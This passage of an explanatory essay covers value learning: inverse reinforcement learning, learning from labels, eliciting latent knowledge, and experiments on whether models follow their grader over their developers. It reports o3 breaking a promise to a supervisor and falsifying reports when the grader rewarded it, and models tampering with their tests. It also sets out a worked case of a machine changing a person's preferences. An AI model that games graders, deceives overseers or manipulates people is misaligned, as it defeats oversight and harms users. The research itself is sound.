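The greater difficulty is that the assumed planner will be wrong. Skalse and Abate think an error-free model of human choice will never be realistic, so they ask which errors are harmless. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes some of the answers. A method that assumes noisy rationality gives the right recommendations in the long run only if people take the best action most often. If Ana would rather have water but drinks coffee on 80% of mornings out of habit, the method will infer that she prefers coffee. In some environments with continuous actions, arbitrarily small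 errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. However, Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which making the model more accurate also made the inferred rewards more accurate.

Recent work makes weaker assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying different film genres. If an observer assumes only that a person's average regret approaches zero over time, it can find the person's best option but cannot reliably tell how good the others are. If it assumes that the person is noisily rational and that their estimates of the rewards become accurate, it can also learn how large the rewards are, provided it knows their sum.

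Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer a reward function from the behaviour of several people who all make mistakes. Someone must first state how far each person's behaviour could be from the best possible. The method then keeps every reward function consistent with these limits. If the limits are correct and the people's behaviour is varied enough, the truly best behaviour will be nearly optimal under every remaining reward function, even if nobody in the data comes close to it. But a reward function that gives everything the same reward always remains, because every behaviour is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need additional rules to avoid choosing it.

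Schwarzer and colleagues train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards from behaviour without a specified planner. It did almost as well as possible on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behaviour, and on simulated robot tasks it inferred rewards even from very poor demonstrations. In theory, with enough data, no other method would do better, provided that people behave the same way in training and in use. An experimenter can define the correct reward for a robot task, but for decisions about someone's health or career, people would have to use their own judgement to supply the very reward the system was supposed to infer.

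### Speech, response times and brains

If Ana says she wishes she drank less coffee, most people would take this as evidence for the habit account. But speaking is also behaviour, and the rational account can explain it by adding a reward for saying those words. The learner can infer what Ana wants from her statement only by assuming that people tend to be sincere and know their own preferences. That assumption is often reasonable, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of questions can change what people say about their values.

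The time people take to choose can also help us infer what they prefer. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that choosing one option more often than another doesn't reveal a preference for it, unless we make assumptions about the randomness in people's choices. For example, suppose Ana prefers tea to juice by 1 unit on 60% of days, and juice to tea by 2 units on the other 40%. She chooses tea more often, but on average she prefers juice by 0.2 units.

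If stronger preferences lead to faster choices, Ana will choose juice faster than tea in this example. So if her juice choices are actually slower, the learner can rule out this kind of explanation and conclude that she prefers tea. More precisely, if she chooses tea with probability *p*, the condition is that at every time *t*

F_juice(*t*) ≤ F_tea(*t*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where F is the share of choices of that drink that she makes within time *t*. With *p* at 60%, the share for juice can be at most 1.5 times the share for tea.

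*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the data that developers use to train language models, in which anonymous people choose the better of two answers. If these people have different preferences, their choices alone do not determine the group's average preference. Adding response times can make it possible to determine the average, even if each person makes only one choice. The result depends on a psychological model in which people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, which happens faster when they prefer one option more strongly.

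Good evidence shows that people make easy choices faster, including choices with an objectively right answer, such as which of two numbers is larger. But a planner that ignores rewards could produce any pattern of response times. The times are informative because the learner assumes that speed is connected to strength of preference.

Looking inside the person's head might provide more information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he might have a better one. Alice decides to call. She might want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, but only by knowing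 what the program's variables stood for. The same problem applies to activity in a brain. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes suggested that even a perfect model of the brain would not be enough without a way to identify beliefs, preferences and biases in it.

### Other measures of simplicity

Penalizing running time as well as length, as Levin's measure does, makes little difference. The no-preference account takes about as long to run as the program for the behaviour. The rational account can be about as fast if its planner can read the reward function's code, because it can find that program there and run it once. Without that access, the planner would have to check the reward for every action, running the program again each time.

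Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either. The rational account has a very simple planner, and the no-preference account has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate accounts, but other accounts could satisfy this rule by treating a person as rational in some situations and as having no preferences in others. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect the right account to be simpler than these.

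### Acting cautiously

A machine could consider several accounts and avoid actions that would be very bad under any of them. This works if the remaining accounts broadly agree. But if the habit account and its reverse have equal weight, the expected benefit of helping Ana drink less coffee is zero, because any gain under one is an equal loss under the other. If every reward function is still possible, no action is safe, because the result about regret also applies to doing nothing.

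Uncertainty about what a person wants can give a machine a reason to manipulate them. Suppose a machine could make Ana pursue a goal that is very easy to achieve. In this invented example, leaving her alone is worth 50. Changing her is worth 48 if her original preferences still count, and 100 if the new goal is what she really wants. If the machine gives the new goal a probability of 10%, changing her has an expected value of 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 100 = 53.2, so a machine that maximizes expected value will change her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as overriding a person's preferences.

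### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. The positive results described above also depend on such assumptions, for example that people usually choose well or that they choose faster when they care more.

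Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will let a learner infer the rest from data. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that if a machine already understands human concepts, its designers might only need to give it a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the findings as roughly true. A participant in the discussion below the post concedes that this would probably not produce exactly the right assumptions, but expects it to come much closer than other approaches.

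## Teaching values by labelled examples

A machine could learn values from people's judgements instead of inferring them from people's behaviour. People label outcomes or answers as good or bad, and the machine picks the simplest concept that fits the labels. Developers already train language models in roughly this way. Human raters or automated graders score a model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well.

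A labeller says directly which outcomes are better, whereas Ana's coffee-drinking was consistent with opposite accounts of what she wanted. The learner still has to assume that labellers are sincere and usually right. Even if they are, the learner will settle on the intended concept only if that concept is simpler, by the learner's own measure, than every rival that fits the labels about as well.

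### Smiling faces

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then give the learned concept to more powerful machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected that a machine with these values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky's essay on the dispute, quotes Hibbard's reply that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do and would never make such an obvious mistake.

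Yudkowsky answers that the mistake is obvious only to someone who knows what the machine is for. A person sorting paintings might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Whether a smiley face counts depends on the labeller's purposes, which the pictures do not show. If every smile in the training pictures belongs to a living person, "happy person" and "smile-shaped object" both fit the labels, and the second may have a shorter description.

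Yudkowsky also argues that human values have no short description, a claim known as the complexity of value. In one of his examples, a future has everything people care about except novelty, so it consists of a single wonderful experience repeated forever. A learner that prefers short descriptions could easily leave novelty out. If novelty takes 30 bits to describe, a learner using minimum description length includes it only if doing so shortens the encoding of the labels by at least 30 bits. Including novelty doesn't shorten the encoding at all if the labellers never see an outcome that is endlessly repetitive but good in every other way.

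But a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Values may take a huge number of bits to describe in a programming language with no terms for people or feelings, but very few in the language of a learner that already has those terms. Hibbard also seems to have been right about recognition, since current language models can easily explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person.

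A machine that recognizes ordinary cases correctly can still choose badly if it searches for the outcome that scores highest. Suppose its concept of a good outcome is wrong about one outcome in a million. Among a billion possible outcomes, it will misjudge about 1,000, and it will choose one of these if the error gives that outcome the top score. The Occam bound does not protect against this, because it covers only new cases from the same source as the examples, and the machine instead selects cases by their score.

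### What the labeller would approve

A system taught values by labelled examples could learn "what the labeller would approve" instead of "what is good", because the first concept fits every label, including the mistaken ones. In CoinRun, where an agent learned to run right instead of getting the coin, the designers could separate the two goals by moving the coin. New labels can't rule out "what the labeller would approve" in the same way, because they too record what the labeller approves.

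Suppose raters make mistakes on 5% of answers, for instance by preferring confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, and a model of the raters can predict exactly when. A learner that uses the concept "good" then needs about 0.29 extra bits per label to record the exceptions. If "what the raters would approve" takes 100 bits more to describe than "good", it gives the shorter total description after about 350 labels. With mistakes on 1% of answers, this takes about 1,240 labels. More careful labelling therefore delays the point at which "what the raters would approve" becomes shorter, but prevents it only if no predictable mistakes remain. Random mistakes don't favour either concept, because neither can predict them.

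Even when every label is correct, several concepts can fit the examples, and the learner's prior determines which one it learns. The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A second program, the reporter, answers questions about the scene using the AI's internal state, and people train it on cases where they know the answer. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", reports what the AI knows. Another, the "human simulator", works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that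 the diamond is safe.

Which reporter is shorter depends on what the AI already contains:

| The AI's concepts | The AI's model of people | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Close to human concepts | None it can reuse | Direct translator |
| Very different from human concepts | Detailed and easy to reuse | Human simulator |
| Close to human concepts | Detailed and easy to reuse | Could be either |

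The direct translator gets longer as the AI's representation of the world diverges from ours, but the human simulator does not, because it only has to reproduce human reasoning. A more capable AI may therefore make the simulator simpler relative to the translator. Penalizing running time could favor the translator, because it can read off conclusions the AI has already reached, while the simulator has to reason through the video as a person would. But if the AI's concepts are strange enough, translating them could take longer than simulating a person. The report looks for conceivable counterexamples to each proposed training method, so it shows that a preference for simplicity might select the wrong reporter, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

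Christiano had described a stranger rival in 2016. Solomonoff's prior gives weight to every program, including short ones that simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Such beings might realize that someone is using this prior to make important decisions. They could make their universe's output match the data until the predictor relies on it, then change the output to serve their own aims. Christiano argued that this program might be shorter than one that models the data's real source, which needs extra bits to specify where in its universe the data are, because the beings would pick out important data themselves. Solomonoff's bound would still limit the number of mistakes, but a few could be enough to serve the beings' aims if they chose when the mistakes happened. One reply is that nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, and a penalty on running time would count heavily against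 simulating whole universes. Another is that the beings may be unable to learn enough about the predictor, including its programming language, to imitate the data. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda also designed a learner that asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree, which protects it as long as the true hypothesis is among them.

### Concepts that different learners share

The case for learning values from labels rests largely on the idea that teacher and learner already share the relevant concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect this. To predict how a container of gas will affect its surroundings, you need its temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule, because those positions have almost no effect further away. Wentworth holds that most things are like this, so a wide range of learners will arrive at the same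 summaries, such as "tree" or "person". If human values can be expressed in such terms, they may have a fairly short description for many kinds of learner.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported some evidence of convergence in 2024. They found that image models and language models tend to treat the same things as similar, and that more capable models match more closely. But the highest match was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers left open whether this counts as strong. The models also learned from pictures and text made by people, so the match may partly reflect human choices. It is also unclear whether "good" resembles "temperature", since people measure temperature the same way everywhere but disagree about what is good.

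A language model may not need a natural concept of goodness, because it can learn the human one from human writing. If a model has a million concepts that are equally easy to pick out, specifying one takes about 20 bits, however long it would take to define from scratch. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it broadly misaligned, which suggests that language models have a general concept of this kind.

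The same 20 bits could also specify "what the grader would approve". Human writing contains plenty about examiners, reviewers and how to please them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes the grader, the user and the developer as "natural abstractions" that any capable model has strong reason to represent. If the intended concept and the grader's approval take equally many bits to specify, predictable mistakes in 5% of labels favour the grader's approval by about 29 bits after 100 labels, or about 400 million to one. Shared concepts therefore make the intended concept easier to learn, but they don't make the grader's approval harder to learn.

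### Testing whom a model follows

A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. A second copy got documents with the two preferences swapped. If *f* is one of the two behaviours, the measure is

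grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the other authority prefers it

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. Using two authorities matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and follow it for their sake.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about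 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was also much more sensitive than the early one in a test that tempted it to falsify reports.

Other tests used coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers trained 36 models from each saved version, covering three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and in the promise test, but weaker and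 less consistent on some other tasks.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different known authority: the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. The method identified the right authority for the first two. The third model's choices favoured users on short problems, but slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The method also detected training that rewarded cheating. On one style choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper with its tests, and from 2 to 15 points in a similar version of Kimi K2.5.

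The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear, perhaps because Olmo's training didn't produce it, but this null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work reliably.

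These experiments show that a model's beliefs about its grader can determine whether the model keeps a promise. They do not show that pleasing the grader is the simpler concept, because nobody measured the length of either concept. Reinforcement learning also directly favours the grader's preferences over the developers' intentions wherever the two differ, so the growing gap could reflect a better fit to the rewards.

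### Why varied training might favour the grader

Many motives can earn high reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists predictions that AIs will pursue reward itself, follow a collection of habits tied to particular situations, or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and points out that training would reinforce the behaviour each of these produces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. When several motives earn the same reward, which one the model ends up with depends partly on the tendencies it starts with and how training spreads them.

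*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this spread, borrowed from population genetics. The change in a behaviour with each batch of training is proportional to

prevalence × average advantage

where prevalence is how common the behaviour is before reinforcement learning, and advantage is how much better than average it scores. A behaviour found in 1% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 initially changes as fast as one found in 5% with an advantage of 0.1. The developers fitted the constant of proportionality to one run. With measurements from before training, the formula then predicted whether different reward functions would make a given misbehaviour more or less common. Prevalence plays a role like that of a prior, but it need not follow description length. A complicated habit that is already common can spread faster than a simple one that is rare.

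*Physics of RL*, a mathematical sketch from 2026, considers a model trained on many kinds of task. On each task, the model either reasons about what will earn reward, which is called reward-seeking here, or uses a skill specific to that task. Training reinforces whichever works better, and each approach improves with use. If the model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task, a skill specific to that task can improve over all of them. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specific skill can improve over at most 100 attempts, while reward-seeking can improve over all 10,000. In the sketch, enough variety lets reward-seeking become the dominant approach even when it starts out very rare, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do.

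The sketch assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help a model that does think about it, which its author calls unrealistic. It also contains no penalty for complexity. A commenter suggested adding a penalty for each skill, which could either encourage or discourage thinking about the grader. That one general strategy might replace many heavily penalised tricks, but if pleasing the grader requires the same tricks, thinking about the grader adds to the total penalty.

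In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework for separating and measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several training pipelines. Arguments about why traits spread are still mostly qualitative, and such measurements could help settle them.

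In the example with 100 kinds of task, reasoning about the grader replaces 100 separate tricks, much as DreamCoder saved bits by defining a shared operation once. But "do what the developers intend" is just as general as "do what the grader rewards", and could replace the same 100 tricks. The variety of tasks can therefore explain why a general strategy beats many specific ones, but not why a model would follow its grader over its developers. A model would do that only if it started out more inclined to do what the grader rewards, got better at it faster, or met tasks on which the grader rewards something the developers did not want.
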